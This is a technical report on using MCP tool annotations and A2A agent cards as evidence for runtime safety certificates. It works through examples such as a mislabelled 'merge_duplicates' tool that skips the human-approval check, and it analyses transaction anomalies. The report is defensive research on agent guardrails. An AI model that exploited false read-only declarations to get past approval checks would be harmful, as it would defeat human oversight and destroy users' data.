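# Self-declared tool annotations and agent cards as evidence for runtime safety certificates

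## What do tool servers and agents declare about themselves?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that lets AI applications discover and call tools offered by separate servers, such as a company database or a folder of files. According to Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Anthropic introduced it in 2024 and the latest revision is dated 28 July 2026. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets AI agents find one another and hand over whole tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation, which has since adopted A2A, reports that Google published the protocol in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, and that more than 150 organisations support it.

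An MCP server can attach *tool annotations*, optional fields that describe how a tool behaves. An A2A agent publishes an *agent card*, a JSON document that lists the agent's identity, address, skills and login requirements. Neither protocol requires anyone other than the publisher (whoever writes and serves the annotations or card) to check them before publication, so both are self-declarations.

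A system that chooses tools and partner agents at run time, when its builders have never seen them, has little to go on except what tool servers and agents declare about themselves. Its builders will be tempted to base safety decisions on these declarations too. They might write them into a runtime safety certificate, a machine-readable safety claim that engineers prepare in advance and whose conditions the system evaluates while it runs. Whether that is sound depends first on what the declarations contain.

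### From the tool list to the call

A tool call involves a language model, a host and a tool server. The model produces text and cannot delete a file by itself. The host is the application, such as a chat program or coding assistant, that runs the model, connects to servers and decides whether a tool call goes ahead. The tool server is the program, local or remote, that carries out the call. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) architecture page makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and handling user consent. MCP's documents further divide the host into a container and the "clients" it creates to talk to servers, but they often use "client" to mean the whole application.

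An invented example will do to follow the sequence: a server that manages a user's notebook. In the order of events that Model Context Protocol (2026) lays out, the host may begin with a `server/discover` request, and the server replies with the protocol versions and features that it supports. The host then sends `tools/list`. The reply contains an array of tool definitions, and one of them might look like this:

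```json
{
  "name": "delete_note",
  "title": "Delete a note",
  "description": "Permanently deletes one note from the local notebook.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "note_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["note_id"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
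}
```

The protocol's Python library requires only a name and an input schema for each tool, according to Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*. The schema specifies the form of the arguments, here a single text string. The description is ordinary prose, and the host normally places it in the model's context with the name to show what the model can request.

Suppose the user wants to delete an old shopping list. The model asks to run `delete_note` on the note that contains it, and the host decides whether to make the call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the official page on tools for the July revision, recommends that a person always be able to refuse. (The recommendation is a SHOULD, which is weaker than a MUST in technical standards.) If the call goes ahead, the host sends the server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments, the server deletes the note, and the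 host passes the result back to the model.

The annotations are not used in that last exchange. The request contains a name and arguments, and the result contains content and an error flag, so the host has nothing to compare with the four values it received earlier. MCP does have one self-declaration that a host can check at runtime. A server may publish an output schema for a tool. If it does, it must return structured results that fit the schema, and the host should validate them. This check covers only the form of the result, so if `delete_note` also emptied the rest of the notebook, its result could still fit the schema.

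Each reply to `tools/list` includes the time, in milliseconds, for which the host may reuse its stored copy. In the official example this is 300,000, or five minutes. The server can change its list before that time is up. If it has announced support for change notices, it should send one, but only to hosts that have subscribed. Since the July revision, lists no longer differ from one connection to the next, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). They may still differ by authorisation, so two users of the same server with different permissions can see different tools. A host that acts on an annotation is therefore relying on what the publisher declared to that caller at the time of the last listing.

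### The four behavioural annotations

The 26 March 2025 revision of MCP added annotations. The annotation object has a `title` field for a display name and four yes-or-no fields about behaviour. The Python library's documentation marks fields that the July 2026 revision changed, and none of these are marked.

| Annotation | If true | If false | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool leaves its environment unmodified | The tool may modify its environment | false |
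| `destructiveHint` | Its modifications may be destructive | Its modifications only add things | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments changes nothing further | A repeated call may have a further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside entities, as a web search does | The tool works in a closed domain, as a memory store does | true |

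The annotations on `delete_note` are accurate when checked against the table. The tool modifies the notebook and destroys data in it. It is idempotent because calling it again with the same identifier has no further effect, and it acts only on a local notebook.

A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog describes how a host might respond to each annotation field. The host can run a read-only tool without a confirmation dialog, but it warns the user before running a destructive one. It can safely retry an idempotent tool after a failure. It should check an open-world tool's output more closely, because the fetched content may include text written by an outsider.

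The definitions are short and leave room for interpretation, most of all in the word "environment". In the Python library, a read-only tool is one that does not modify "its environment". The C# library's definition, in Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, is stricter. It requires that the tool have no side effects beyond using computing resources and that it not create, update or delete data in any system. A search tool might log every query on its operator's machine. A publisher who takes "environment" to mean the user's files could call that tool read-only in good faith, but the label would be false under the C# definition. The word "external" makes `openWorldHint` similarly ambiguous, as the blog post acknowledges. It might mean outside the company network or anything beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs.

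### Why silence counts as the worst case

When a field is missing, a host should assume the default in the table. It should therefore treat a tool with no annotations as one that modifies things, perhaps destructively, is unsafe to call twice, and interacts with an open world. A missing annotation carries no information about the tool, since the developer may never have heard of annotations or may have written the server before they existed. If hosts assumed that unannotated tools were safe, they would take the fewest precautions with a tool that wipes a database just because nobody had described it. MCP's designers kept the fields optional so that servers would stay easy to write, and the pessimistic defaults prevent a tool from appearing safe because its annotations were left out.

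All four annotations default to their most cautious value, so a publisher can only use them to declare a tool safer than the defaults imply. Writing `destructiveHint: true` on a tool that already counts as modifying its environment gives a host that honours the defaults no new reason for caution. Only `readOnlyHint: true`, `destructiveHint: false`, `idempotentHint: true` and `openWorldHint: false` can change what such a host does, and each gives it a reason to be less cautious. When one of these values is wrong, it is a *false reassurance*, a self-declaration that makes a tool seem safer than it is, by mistake or by intent.

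Applying the defaults also takes a little care, because in the Python library a missing field is `None` and the default appears only in the documentation. Python treats `None` as false in a condition, so a programmer who writes the obvious test, "if the destructive hint is set, ask the user", will let every unannotated tool through without asking. The same mistake with `openWorldHint` also errs on the unsafe side. It does no harm with `readOnlyHint` and `idempotentHint`, which default to false.

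Two of the four fields, `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint`, have meaning only when a third, `readOnlyHint`, is false. `destructiveHint` separates modifications that overwrite or remove from those that only add, so it does not apply to a tool that modifies nothing. `idempotentHint` does not apply either, since a second call to a tool without effects also has no effect. `destructiveHint` formally defaults to true, but in a tool annotated only with `readOnlyHint: true`, the default does not conflict with the annotation. The host reads `readOnlyHint` first and, if it is true, ignores both dependent fields.

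A publisher can therefore declare only ten different things about a tool's behaviour in these four yes-or-no fields, although the fields have sixteen combinations. Read-only tools can differ only in `openWorldHint`, which gives two cases, while modifying tools can differ in all three fields other than `readOnlyHint`, which gives eight. `readOnlyHint` matters most because setting it to true makes two of the other three fields irrelevant.

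### The rule about trusted servers

The official page on tools warns directly under the annotations field that "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers." The libraries add that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

Under the rule, whether a client can rely on an annotation depends on whether it trusts the server, but the protocol sets no procedure by which a server becomes trusted and no credential that would show it. According to the blog post, the designers disagreed about what an untrusted hint is good for and compromised by letting each client decide how much weight to give the hints, based on what it knows about the server. That knowledge has to come from outside the protocol. A company that runs its own internal servers behind a login has it, but someone who has just installed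 a server from the internet mostly does not.

A server's reported name doesn't help a host decide whether to trust its other declarations. Servers are supposed to include their name and version in every result, but the Python library's documentation calls this information "self-reported and unverified", suitable for display, logging and debugging but never for security. Two servers may also share a name. A host that kept a list of trusted servers by reported name would be using one self-declaration to support another.

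The rule lifts the duty to treat annotations as untrusted when they come from a trusted server, but those annotations can still be false. Under the accompanying note, all of these properties are hints that may not describe the tool faithfully, with no exception for trusted servers. That seems right, because a developer with good intentions can still copy annotations from one tool to the next and forget to change them.

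### The agent card

An A2A agent describes itself in a single file, the agent card, which it publishes at a fixed path on its own domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. Guides from 2025 may give the older name `agent.json`, which version 0.3 of the protocol replaced in July of that year. Another agent needs to know the domain to find the card at this path. A2A doesn't specify how it learns the domain, which can come from a registry or from its own configuration.

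Google Cloud's reference for version 1 of the protocol, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, calls the card "a self-describing manifest". The card has fourteen top-level fields, eight of them required. The last column of the table shows which fields contain natural language that a model reads, following *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026).

| Field | Required | Contents | Free text for a model |
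|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | yes | Name for human readers | yes |
| `description` | yes | What the agent is for | yes |
| `supportedInterfaces` | yes | Addresses, with transport and protocol version, in order of preference | no |
| `version` | yes | The agent's own version | no |
| `capabilities` | yes | Optional protocol features, such as streaming | no |
| `defaultInputModes` | yes | Media types the agent accepts | no |
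| `defaultOutputModes` | yes | Media types the agent returns | no |
| `skills` | yes | What the agent can do | yes |
| `provider` | no | Organisation behind the agent | yes |
| `documentationUrl` | no | Link to documentation | no |
| `securitySchemes` | no | Ways for a caller to log in | no |
| `securityRequirements` | no | Which of those a caller needs | no |
| `signatures` | no | Cryptographic signatures over the card | no |
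| `iconUrl` | no | Link to an icon | no |

The count of four free-text fields is probably too low. In Google's reference, extensions (listed under `capabilities`) and login schemes can each include a description, and an orchestrator that passes the whole agent card to its model passes those descriptions too.

Two of the names are easy to misread. `capabilities` covers protocol features, such as whether the agent can stream its answers, not what the agent can do in the world. The two `security` fields specify how a caller proves its identity to the agent, which protects the agent from strangers but gives no assurance about how the agent will treat the caller's data.

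What the agent does in the world appears under `skills`. Each skill needs an identifier, a name, a description and some keywords, and may add example requests. A skill on an invented notebook agent might read:

```json
{
  "id": "tidy-notebook",
  "name": "Tidy a notebook",
  "description": "Organises notes and clears out what is no longer needed.",
  "tags": ["notes", "organisation"],
  "examples": ["Clean up my notes from last year"]
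}
```

"Clears out" could mean that the agent deletes old notes, moves them to an archive, or asks the user first. A reader would guess that it deletes them, and a model probably would too, but the core card has no field in which the publisher could specify this. Google's reference describes skills as "largely a descriptive concept", standing for behaviours the agent is likely to succeed at. The list therefore advertises what the agent is good at without limiting what else it may do. A publisher could add a stricter statement through an extension, which has its own web identifier and parameters, but only callers that know the extension could use the statement.

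### From card to delegated task

Guirao Aguilera and his co-authors describe how an *orchestrator*, the agent that delegates work, uses agent cards. A user gives the orchestrator a task and the addresses of one or more providers. The orchestrator fetches their cards, parses them and places the free-text fields in the context of its own language model. The model uses that text to decide whether one of the advertised agents suits the task. If one does, the orchestrator contacts it at an address from the same card. No person needs to read the card.

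In version 1.0, the orchestrator contacts the remote agent with a `SendMessage` request, which can contain text, files or structured data. The remote agent may open a task in response. The orchestrator can check the task's state or subscribe to updates until the task completes, fails, is cancelled or is refused. The remote agent returns any output as "artifacts".

By design, the orchestrator sees very little of what happens in between. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its principles, meaning that agents work together using the capabilities they declare and the information they exchange, without revealing their plans or how their tools work. The notebook agent may well be an MCP host itself, with `delete_note` among its tools and accurate annotations on it. Those annotations reach the notebook agent but not the orchestrator, which instead gets the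 sentence about clearing out what is no longer needed.

### Four booleans against a page of prose

An MCP annotation describes one operation, and its meaning is fixed apart from some ambiguity in the word "environment". If `readOnlyHint: true` is wrong, someone could in principle demonstrate this by calling the tool and finding that something has changed. Each tool can also have a prose description, which the model reads, but the behavioural fields are separate, so a host can check one with a single comparison and without using a model.

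An agent card describes a whole agent, across any task a caller might send. The parts that a program can evaluate exactly, such as addresses and media types, cover how to communicate with the agent. The card uses prose to describe what the agent will do, and someone has to interpret that prose to answer a yes-or-no safety question. In an automatic system, a language model does this. An orchestrator that bases a decision on a card therefore relies on both its own model's reading and the honesty of the publisher, whose suitability is in question.

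The protocols also differ in the guidance they give recipients. MCP has its "untrusted unless" rule, though the rule is incomplete. Guirao Aguilera and his co-authors found that the A2A specification gives no binding guidance on judging a card's trustworthiness beyond checking that it fits the schema. The skill above fits the schema, and would still fit if the agent behind it deleted every note it could reach.

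## What does a runtime safety certificate require of its evidence?

Engineers outside AI have long built systems from components whose makers never worked together. A farmer can connect one manufacturer's tractor to another's baler, and the two machines must be safe together. Research on such systems produced two ideas that also apply to tool annotations and agent cards. Runtime certification leaves part of the safety check until the system is running, and a conditional safety certificate specifies in advance what that check must find.

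### Why nobody can certify the whole system in advance

Certification is a judgement that a given system will not pose unacceptable risks in a given context. Rushby (2008) writes in *Runtime Certification?* that traditional approaches need the software, the system around it and all the supporting analyses in their final form. An aircraft manufacturer can supply these, but a builder cannot if the system's configuration is not settled until installation, loading or operation.

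There are too many possible combinations to check them all beforehand. If farmers can choose among 30 tractors, 40 balers and 10 add-on sensors, there are 12,000 combinations, and each new tractor adds another 400. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2015), in *WAP*, report that products then on sale that let a baler or similar implement drive a tractor worked only in fixed pairs that the manufacturers had analysed together. Fraunhofer IESE, the German research institute that developed the ConSerts method, says on its page *ConSerts* that a final safety case during development is "virtually impossible" for systems that form at run time in general. The same problem applies to an assistant that discovers its tools through MCP, and its servers may also change their tool lists while it is working.

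Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* that waiting until run time has one advantage, because many quantities that were open during development have definite values by then. The system needs to examine only the configuration that exists, rather than the 12,000 that were possible.

Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, had already attacked certification by standards as hugely expensive and a barrier to innovation in *Just-in-Time Certification* (2007). His 2008 paper starts from the *assurance case*, a document that sets out the safety claims, the evidence for them and the argument that connects the two. He proposes to write the assumptions of the argument out as well, so that each part of the case has the form

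A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

which reads: if the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, the design S meets the requirement R. People establish this in advance. Once the assumptions are explicit, a program can monitor some of them during operation, and an alarm tells the system that its safety argument may no longer apply. Rushby does not want monitoring to replace the work before deployment, and he regards certification as ultimately a human judgement.

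A monitor also cannot check every assumption. In August 2005, a Boeing 777's air data unit restarted near Perth while two of its accelerometers were faulty. The restart procedure assumed at most one faulty accelerometer, and the autopilot responded to essentially random inputs. A monitor for that assumption would have had to detect which accelerometers were faulty, and Rushby notes that fault tolerance would be easy if systems could always do this.

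### How a ConSert works

Schneider and Trapp of Fraunhofer IESE put the idea into a form that separate machines can exchange, called a *conditional safety certificate*, or ConSert. A ConSert contains several alternative *guarantees*, which are safety properties that a component offers. Each guarantee has two kinds of conditions. A *demand* is a safety property that another component must provide. *Runtime evidence* is a fact that the system checks while it runs, using any check that gives a yes-or-no result.

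Schneider and colleagues explain the method with a round baler, a machine that gathers rows of cut grass and rolls them into bales. The baler takes over the tractor's speed and steering to guide it along the row. When a bale reaches its preset size, the tractor stops and the baler ejects the bale. An optional scanner on the front of the tractor measures the row ahead.

The baler's manufacturer begins with the hazards, one of which is that the tractor starts moving by itself when it should be standing still. The farm machinery standard ISO 25119 has tables for rating a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how well people could avert it and how often they are exposed. Here the harm is life-threatening and nobody can avert it. Near housing, where bystanders are present for 1 to 10 per cent of the operating time, the tables require performance level d. The performance level sets how rigorously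 engineers must prevent the fault. In remote fields, exposure is a tenth as high, and the less strict level c is enough.

The manufacturer then defines three guarantees and ranks them from best to worst. The best allows full automation anywhere, the middle one allows it only in certain areas, and the last allows no automatic steering and no acceleration from standstill. Each guarantee gets a Boolean condition, a formula that combines yes-or-no inputs with "and" and "or". For this one hazard, and leaving the scanner aside, the conditions might look like this:

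```
full automation anywhere       = tractor guarantees level d
full automation, remote areas  = tractor guarantees level c or better
                                 AND position is remote
constrained operation          = always true
```

The tractor's level is a demand, and the position is runtime evidence. The baler could get the position from GPS and an annotated map, though Schneider and colleagues add that this mechanism would itself have to be safe. The last guarantee has no conditions, so the baler always has something it can safely do.

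Evaluation starts when the farmer couples the machines and switches the baling application on. Components that depend on no others are evaluated first, so the tractor checks its runtime evidence, determines which of its guarantees hold, and passes the result to the baler. The baler uses the result in its formulas and selects the best guarantee that is true. With a level c tractor in a remote field, that is the middle guarantee. Beside a playground, the position condition is false, so the same machines may run only in the constrained mode.

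The baler needs a certificate for the whole combination because machines that are safe separately may not be safe together. The tractor's manufacturer can vouch for the tractor's brakes and controls but has never analysed how a baler will use them. In the example, the manufacturers have agreed that whoever makes the controlling application is responsible for the combined system it controls. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) extends this to cooperating machines in general. One system orchestrates the others and is responsible for the safety of the whole group while they cooperate.

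### People issue the certificate

The evaluation is simple enough for a very small computer, and it is the only automatic part of the method. Schneider and colleagues write that "safety experts, independent organizations, or authorized bodies" issue a ConSert after "a stringent manual check of the safety argument". The manufacturer has to support every guarantee with evidence and document what follows from every demand. The 2024 paper repeats this requirement almost unchanged, after more than ten years of work with ConSerts.

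In the example, the tractor reports its guarantee about standing still to the baler as `SelfAcc{,Standstill}.AgPL = d`. This line is about as long as `readOnlyHint: true` and, by itself, about as informative. A careless manufacturer could put it into a tractor's software without analysing anything, and the baler's formulas would give the same answer. The baler can rely on the line only because the baler's manufacturer knows how such lines are produced.

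Recent certificates for AI agents automate far more than this, but they also start from facts that somebody has to supply. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on runtime guardrails, uses the word "certified" only when a guardrail either enforces a policy relative to fixed predicates (yes-or-no judgements that the theory takes as given) or keeps risk below a bound under explicit statistical assumptions. If a predicate is "this tool is read-only", the theorem holds relative to the predicate's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

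### The customer-records assistant

Consider an assistant that handles a company's customer records with tools from third parties. The company wants a certificate with one guarantee: the assistant deletes no record without a person's approval. To support it, the certificate makes one demand: every tool that the assistant calls without approval is read-only. For each call, the host evaluates

```
call may go ahead = a person has approved it OR the tool is read-only
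```

The host can establish the approval itself, because it shows the dialog and receives the click. It can't observe the tool's behaviour in the same way, but it does have `readOnlyHint`, which is machine-readable and has a name that matches the demand. The Model Context Protocol blog suggests much the same use of the hint for trusted servers. Suppose the company's engineers go further and accept the hint alone as meeting the demand, whichever server it comes from.

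One of the servers offers two tools. `find_customer` looks up a record, and its publisher has correctly marked it read-only. `merge_duplicates` combines two entries for the same person and deletes the spare one, but it is also marked read-only because the developer copied the first tool and forgot to change the annotation. When an employee asks the assistant to sort out two entries for a J. Martin, the model requests `merge_duplicates` and the host finds `readOnlyHint: true`. The condition is true, so no dialog appears and the tool deletes one entry. If the entries belonged to two different people, the company has lost a customer's data, even though the guarantee held according to its certificate.

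The host evaluated the formula correctly. The error is in what the engineers fed into it, which is easy to see in Rushby's notation. In its safety argument, the company assumes that the tool is read-only and concludes that it deletes nothing. But the host checked that the publisher had *declared* the tool read-only. To reach the same conclusion from that check, the company must also assume that every tool declared read-only is read-only. It has no evidence for this, and Model Context Protocol's rule about trusted servers doesn't allow it to assume this for every server.

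If the developer had left the annotation out, the host would have asked the employee. Missing or overcautious hints therefore lead to some unnecessary dialogs but don't invalidate the certificate, whereas a hint that wrongly describes a tool as safe can invalidate it.

A statistical certificate would have the same problem. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) put a filter between a language model and its tools and compute an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe outcome during a task. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no facts to describe the situation, such as whether an irreversible call has already run. For each situation and type of call, they list every situation that could come next. The method then counts how often each one followed in logs of earlier calls and adds a margin for what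 the logs may have missed. The limit applies to any model behind the filter. In one experiment, seven controllers, six of them built on open-weights models, caused no unsafe outcome in 1,050 episodes.

The size of the margin comes from the formula

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2) · R / δ ) )

where n is the number of logged calls used, k the number of outcomes on the list, R the number of combinations of situation and call, and δ the accepted probability that some margin is too small. The calculation may move up to β/2 of the probability onto the worst outcome. Take 1,000 logged calls to `merge_duplicates` in which nothing happened to disappear, two possible outcomes (record kept, record deleted), 100 combinations and a δ of 5 per cent. Then β is about 0.129, and the certificate must still allow for a chance of roughly 6.4 per cent that the next call deletes a record. With 10,000 clean calls,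 the allowance would be about 2 per cent.

Suppose an engineer fills in the lists from the tools' annotations and crosses out "record deleted" because of `readOnlyHint: true`. Only one outcome remains, so there is nothing to learn from logs and the method sets the margin for such calls to zero. The publisher's declaration has then removed an allowance that 10,000 observations could only reduce to 2 per cent. Baheri and Wei state that adding an outcome to a list is always safe and that omitting a possible one breaks the guarantee.

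### Five tests for a statement used as evidence

Comparing the tractor's guarantee with the read-only hint suggests what a statement needs before a certificate can depend on it. The following list is original to this report.

1. The statement has a definite meaning.
2. Someone accountable has checked it.
3. It describes the version now running.
4. It is bound to the component that the system actually calls.
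5. Someone or something would notice if it failed.

**Definite meaning.** Schneider and colleagues require an industry to formalise and standardise its safety properties before anyone uses them to write guarantees or demands. The tractor's line specifies a fault, the condition in which it matters and a level from a published standard, so both manufacturers interpret it the same way. `readOnlyHint` comes close but does not define how far a tool's "environment" extends. If `find_customer` archives entries that nobody has opened for two years, its publisher may consider this housekeeping inside the server, while the company finds that records have vanished. An agent card is much further from meeting this requirement, because a sentence such as "clears out what is no longer needed" has no truth value that a Boolean formula could use until a model has interpreted it.

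**An accountable checker.** In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) describe a system in which an agent must attach a mathematical proof to every tool call, showing that the call respects an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct, so the constraints hold even for a hostile agent. But the proofs are about models of the tools, and the parties still have to trust that those models describe the world correctly. If the model of a booking tool left out a fee, an agent could prove that it had kept to a budget of 2,000 euros and still spend more. The parties therefore review the evidence for the tools' descriptions before they sign the contract, and assign each remaining assumption to someone who agrees to answer for it. In the customer-records example, only the developer who forgot to change the annotation has looked at it,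 and the company has no agreement with him.

A check applies only to the version of the software that the checker saw. If the publisher of `find_customer` installs a new release overnight that also removes duplicates, last month's review no longer applies, even though the tool's name and annotation haven't changed. If the tool runs on a remote server, the company has no copy of the code to inspect for changes. Ciliberto and colleagues address this in their Airlock with *remote attestation*, in which a machine supplies cryptographic proof of the software it is running. Both parties verify the running build before they sign. Even that would not cover every change, since Rushby also counts "software aging" as a cause of failure, where the program stays the same but its surroundings change. For example, a tool that was harmless last year may start to cause deletions after an administrator adds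 a clean-up rule to the database behind it.

**The component actually called.** An accurate, up-to-date statement can still describe a different component from the one called. Suppose the company has reviewed `find_customer` on one server, and the assistant later connects to a second server that offers a tool of the same name. If the certificate identifies tools by name, the review of the first tool also covers calls to the second. Ciliberto and colleagues bind each contract to a particular running instance of the Airlock, so it matters little who hosts that instance. An MCP annotation arrives in the same message as the tool's name, which connects it to an entry in a list but doesn't establish that the program answering the call is the one somebody examined.

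**Noticing failure.** In February 2005, two of the four engines on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped over Europe for lack of fuel. The tanks feeding the other two were nearly empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. Rushby recounts that two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks, and the healthier one sent the commands. Both had known faults. The one rated healthier could not drive the data bus, so its correct commands never reached the pumps. The backup systems stayed off because the computers signalled that at least one of them had not failed. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam.

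The backups depended on the fuel computers' report about themselves, and nothing else on the aircraft showed in time that it was wrong. Rushby suggests monitoring the effect, such as by requiring the pumps to run at least once an hour. For the customer records, the equivalent is a count of entries or a log of deletions that the database keeps and the tools cannot alter. A tool call's result is not sufficient evidence, because `merge_duplicates` can delete an entry and still return an ordinary reply.

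A monitor of this kind detects a deletion only after it has happened. It can stop the assistant from relying on the same annotation again, and the company can restore the record if it has a backup, but the guarantee was that no record would be deleted without approval. To support that guarantee, the completed certificate will need a condition that the host can establish before the call.

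## How much could the declarations guarantee if they were all true?

If every annotation and agent card were true, the company with the customer-records assistant would get its guarantee. `merge_duplicates` would be marked `readOnlyHint: false`, the host would ask the employee for approval, and no tool could delete a record without it. A true annotation is good evidence for a guarantee about individual calls when both concern the same property.

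People also want an assistant to pay a bill only once, leave nothing behind when it abandons a task, and keep customers' details inside the company. Even true declarations can't guarantee properties like these, because publishers have no field in which to declare the relevant facts.

### The invoice and the flight

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examine what can go wrong when an AI agent uses other people's tools to carry out a task in several steps. For their model, they borrow from database research, where a *transaction* groups operations so that either all of them take effect or none does. A database can undo an unfinished transaction, but an agent usually can't undo an email it has sent or a card payment it has charged.

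The model separates what happened in the world from what the host knows about it. An *operation*, such as paying an invoice, may take several *attempts*. Each attempt either had an effect or didn't, but to the host its outcome may be confirmed, failed or unknown. A *workflow*, such as booking a trip, combines several operations. The host ends a workflow by committing it (treating it as done) or aborting it. An effect survives unless a later action, such as a refund, neutralises it. The execution is safe if the surviving effects fit the way the workflow ended. Trofimov and Novikov list eight patterns that break this rule, which they call anomalies.

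In one of them, an agent pays the same invoice twice:

| Step | In the world | What the host knows |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | The supplier receives the money | No reply arrives, so the outcome is unknown |
| Second attempt | The supplier receives the money again | The payment is confirmed |

After the first attempt, the host has no safe way to finish the workflow. If it tries again, it may pay twice. If it assumes success, it may close the order with the invoice unpaid. If it requests a refund, it may receive money it never paid, and if it gives up without requesting one, it may leave a payment in place. Waiting avoids these errors but leaves the order open. Database systems have recovery procedures that eventually resolve this kind of uncertainty. A third-party tool doesn't take part in those procedures, so the host can't find out whether the payment went through unless the tool offers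 a way to check, such as a status lookup.

In another anomaly, the agent has a budget of 1,500 euros for a trip. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, which puts the trip 100 euros over budget. The agent aborts the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user loses 900 euros.

Even if every annotation on `book_flight` is true, a host can still buy a ticket without warning the user. The tool modifies something, deals with an outside airline and buys a second seat if the host calls it again, so the correct values for three fields are clear: `readOnlyHint: false`, `openWorldHint: true` and `idempotentHint: false`. `destructiveHint` is less obvious. A booking costs money, but in MCP's terms it only adds something, so an honest publisher can write `destructiveHint: false`. A host that warns only about destructive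 tools will then buy the ticket without a warning. None of the four fields covers whether anyone can undo the purchase.

The agent could have asked for both prices first, or placed holds that expire unless it confirms them. Both approaches depend on the tool, since a host can check a budget in advance only if it can learn the prices without buying anything. An agent that haggles on a user's behalf can't do this, because it has to make an offer to find out how the other side will react.

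For each anomaly, Trofimov and Novikov work out what the tool side would have to provide before a host could rule out that anomaly in general. They then ask whether MCP's annotations can express those requirements.

| Anomaly | What goes wrong | What the host would need | Expressible in annotations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | One operation takes effect twice | Recognition of repeated attempts | In part, by `idempotentHint` |
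| Missing effect | The workflow commits without an effect it needs | A definite outcome, and a way to commit several effects together | No |
| Orphaned compensation | The host reverses something that may not have happened | A definite outcome before the reversal | No |
| Residue | An aborted workflow leaves an effect behind | Prevention or a reliable way to undo | No |
| Premature effect | An effect goes out before the workflow is settled | A preview or a hold | No |
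| Contaminated effect | A lasting effect relies on one that the host later withdraws | Tracking of dependencies and control over the commit | No |
| Conflicting effects | Two workflows change the same thing in no fixed order | Coordination of access to it | No |
| Phantom compensation | An outsider has already acted on an effect that the host withdraws | Control over who sees the effect | No |

Trofimov and Novikov don't claim to have proved that their list is complete. They also exclude misdescribed tools from the model, such as one whose publisher calls it reversible when it isn't, so the gaps in the table remain even when every declaration is true. Because these are gaps in the vocabulary, some tools may be better than their annotations can show. A payment service may well refuse to pay the same invoice twice, but its publisher can say so only in the description or the input schema, and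 a host would have to learn this separately for each tool.

Adding more fields to the declarations would not solve every problem either. If a workflow needs irreversible effects from two tools, a crash between the calls can leave one effect in place without the other. The host can't repair this alone, because both tools would have to support preparing their effects and then committing them together.

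### Why a truthful `idempotentHint` does not make every retry safe

The Model Context Protocol blog says that a host can safely retry an idempotent tool. This is correct for some tools, but it depends on something the hint doesn't cover.

A payment service can recognise a retry by its *idempotency key*, a unique identifier that the caller creates for each operation and sends with every attempt. When the same key arrives again, the service returns the original outcome without making a second payment.

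`idempotentHint` refers only to calls with the same arguments. Suppose a company owes a supplier two instalments of 500 euros and pays them with a tool, `pay_supplier`, that takes the supplier's name and an amount. If the tool is idempotent, it treats the second instalment as a repeat of the first and never pays it. If it isn't, a retry after a lost reply may pay the first instalment twice. Neither value of the hint rules out both errors, because the arguments don't show whether a call is a new payment or another attempt at an old one.

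If `pay_supplier` also required an invoice number, that number would serve as the key, and a truthful `idempotentHint: true` would rule out a double payment for the same invoice. The host would have to work this out from the input schema, because the annotation is the same with or without the invoice number.

Other people may also act between two attempts. Suppose a host calls `delete_file` on `report.txt` and the reply gets lost. A colleague then saves a new file under the same name, and the retry deletes it. The tool is idempotent, since two calls in a row have the same effect as one, but here the colleague's save came between the calls. The hint also covers only retries with exactly the same arguments, so it no longer applies if the host asks the model to try again and the model rewords the payment reference.

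The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives each request an ID, but the ID can't serve as a key for matching a retry to the original request. Since the July 2026 revision, a broken response stream loses the request in progress, and MCP requires the client to re-issue it with a new ID. The server then receives two requests, and nothing in the protocol links them.

*Tasks*, an optional extension for long-running work, help somewhat. The server returns a handle that the host can use to check whether the work has finished. As Trofimov and Novikov note, the handle can get lost before it reaches the host, which leaves the original uncertainty in place. The July redesign also removed the request that listed existing tasks, so the host can't use it to find a missing one.

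### One tool with many possible effects

The company might give its assistant a tool called `run_query`, which passes any query to the customer database, whether it looks up a telephone number or deletes a table. One set of annotations has to cover every query, so an honest publisher has to describe the worst case, and the host asks for approval before every lookup. The guarantee about deletions still formally holds, but an employee who has approved fifty harmless lookups may approve a deletion without reading the dialog.

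*SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) describes the same problem with a tool called `manage_files`, which must be declared destructive even when the model only uses it to read a file. In this Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a proposed change to MCP, Sam Morrow of GitHub suggests that the host send the intended arguments in a `tools/resolve` request before the call. The server would reply with a tool definition for those arguments, so `manage_files` with the action "read" would come back as read-only. Hosts that don't use the new request would still get the worst-case annotations.

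This works well when one argument selects the action. With `run_query`, the server has to analyse the query, and even a query that looks like a simple lookup may call a stored function that changes data. A reviewer of the proposal asked what a host should do if the reply contains a different input schema, since the arguments the host was about to send might no longer be valid. A publisher can avoid many of these problems today by offering separate tools for reading and writing, each with its own annotations.

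### Reading can give data away

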